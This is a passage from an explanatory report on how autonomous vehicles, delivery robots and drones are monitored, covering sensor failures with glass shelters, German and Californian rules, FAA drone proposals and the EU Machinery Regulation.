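That reasoning holds only if the sensors fail for different reasons. If each of three sensors misses one obstacle in 1,000, independently of the others, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion encounters. But if none of the three can detect clean glass, and one obstacle in 10,000 is clean glass, the robot will hit something 100,000 times as often as the first calculation suggests. The Connected Dependability Cage might also have missed this failure, because its function monitor checks for disagreement and the sensors would all have reported empty space.

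Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects changes in light and reflection played a part. Dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect in winter, and rain can wash it clear. One of his doctoral students, Malakhi Hopkins, is developing an ultrasonic sensor for such cases, since sound does not pass through glass. Adding this sensor to a camera would help more than adding a second camera, because the two would fail for different reasons.

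Serve updated its software to slow its robots near bus shelters. The fix is sensible because it relies on the map rather than the sensors that failed, but it protects only against mapped glass. Coco told its staff never to take a robot through a shelter and gave them more training. Its software could enforce the same rule by treating every mapped shelter as a blocked zone, which would work even when a tired employee forgets.

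The fourth layer worked in both cases. Serve sent a crew that cleared up the glass, and Coco sent one to retrieve its robot, Popular Science reports. Neither company said how long its crew took. A nearby barbershop owner heard the Coco crash, so the public may again have known before the operator did.

Staff can also respond to an incident better than any unit could. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, remote staff called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

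### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has some of the most detailed monitoring rules for driverless cars. Its Road Traffic Act has allowed them since 2021 in operating areas that the authorities approve in advance. Each car must have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who must be able to deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres it proposes. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), sets out the requirements for the car.

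The car must be able to drive without constant supervision and must report any impairment of its functions to the supervisor immediately. It must put itself in a minimal risk condition if it has a relevant fault, reaches the edge of its approved area, loses its radio link, is accessed by someone without authorisation, or would otherwise break traffic law. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and stop.

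German law defines the minimal risk condition more strictly than the British standard does. It requires the car to stop at the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. A taxi stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road, like some of those in Wuhan, would meet that definition only if it could not have reached anywhere safer.

Under section 1f of the Act, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvres that a car proposes, deactivate the car when it signals that this is necessary, and evaluate its reports about its own condition. When a car goes into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. This last duty addresses a problem seen in Wuhan, where some passengers waited a long time to reach anyone.

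All of these duties begin with a signal from the car, so German law has the same gap as Waymo's design. The supervisor has no explicit duty to look for a car that reports nothing. A car with an incorrect position estimate could also leave its approved area without triggering the stop the Act requires at the boundary.

The operating regulation, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), also requires the car's keeper, normally the operator, to prove that it can deactivate the car at any time anywhere in the operating area. No mobile network is that reliable, so in practice the keeper has to rely on the car stopping automatically when the link is lost. The Act sets no limit on how long the link may be down before the car must stop, and a short limit would cause many needless stops on an unreliable network.

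German regulators can also demand more than an American senator can. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may require access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, and it must withdraw the licence for a type of car if it cannot rule out a danger to life. A car's keeper is liable for damage whether or not anyone was at fault, and a technical defect is generally no excuse. A supervisor who negligently breaches the monitoring duties can also be personally liable.

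Parliament amended the regulation in spring 2026. Deutscher Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) changed only the section on trial permits and left the monitoring duties as they were.

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants some of these requirements relaxed. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), it objects to a full inspection of every car every 90 days and to a compulsory test drive as part of the extended pre-departure check. It argues that the cars continuously diagnose themselves and already undergo regular vehicle inspections.

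The complaint about a fixed interval is reasonable, since a car that drives all day wears faster than one that stands in a depot. The argument from self-diagnosis is much weaker, because an inspection can find faults that the car's own software has missed. An operator could make a better case for longer intervals by publishing how many faults its inspections found that the cars had not reported.

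### California's driverless cars

California requires a company testing driverless cars to maintain a communication link with each car and to continuously monitor both the link and the car's status. Software that tracks heartbeats and error codes can do this without a person watching, so an event-driven design like Waymo's is compatible with the rule.

Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a law passed in 2024, has required companies to staff a telephone line for emergency officials at all times. Each car must also have a device that lets a police officer or firefighter beside it talk to remote staff. Officials can also declare an emergency geofence, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

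The motor vehicle department's 2026 regulations also require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Waymo's hotline took far longer during the San Francisco power cut, before this rule applied. To meet the limit in a similar emergency, a company will probably need separate staff to answer officials' calls.

Unlike an ordinary geofence, an emergency geofence can keep cars away from a police operation, but it needs a working link and cars that can move. The company has two minutes to issue its order, but a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave. An official also has to remember to send the message while dealing with the emergency.

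Like the quarterly reports on immobilised cars, these rules do little to reveal a car that is driving normally in the wrong place.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules requires the pilot of a small drone, or an observer, to keep it in sight, and allows each pilot to fly only one at a time. Companies that want to fly drones out of sight, or have one pilot control several at once, need waivers or other special approval.

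The FAA proposed a general rule for longer flights, Part 108, in August 2025. It would make the company, rather than an individual pilot, responsible for safety. An operations supervisor would oversee the operation, and flight coordinators would monitor the flights and intervene when necessary. The drones would fly automatically, with staff giving simple commands instead of steering. A drone that lost its link would have to follow a preplanned response. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval, a delivery company could have up to 100 drones in use.

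A final rule can change these proposed terms, and until one takes effect, such flights still operate under Part 107 and its waivers. Like the German law, the proposal combines a named human role with automatic behaviour when contact fails. The Fire Scout and the Reaper both had a planned response, but neither flight ended as the crew intended. A rule that requires only a plan therefore does not specify who checks that the drone is following it.

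### Pavement robots and humanoids

None of these rules was written for pavement robots. In the United States, states and cities set their own rules for them. Texas requires a person to actively control or monitor a delivery robot, but a company could argue that an assistant on call for 50 robots is monitoring all of them. Estonia's requirement to notify the emergency services did not help in Tallinn, because it covers only injuries that the operator can recognise.

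GRASP Lab reports that Chicago has about 100 delivery robots under a trial programme that ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts. In December 2025 the city added a category for robots to 311, its telephone and online complaints service. These complaints give the city a record that does not come from the companies, although many will be about robots that are working normally.

Humanoids have even fewer specific rules. The draft ISO standard for robots that balance covers only industrial machines, and it deals with how a robot moves and stops, not who must monitor it.

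The largest change in Europe will probably come from the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers mobile machines that work autonomously, which probably includes many delivery robots and humanoids, though not cars with their own type approval. Such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely, stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert them to dangerous situations. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

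That last condition resembles a renewable permission and has the same conflict between safety and needless stops. The requirement for an accurate view is stricter than anything in the German list, because a robot that reports a false position would not meet it even if everything on the map looked normal. The regulation does not specify how a manufacturer should prove this accuracy. A comparison with a sensor outside the robot would be the most convincing evidence.
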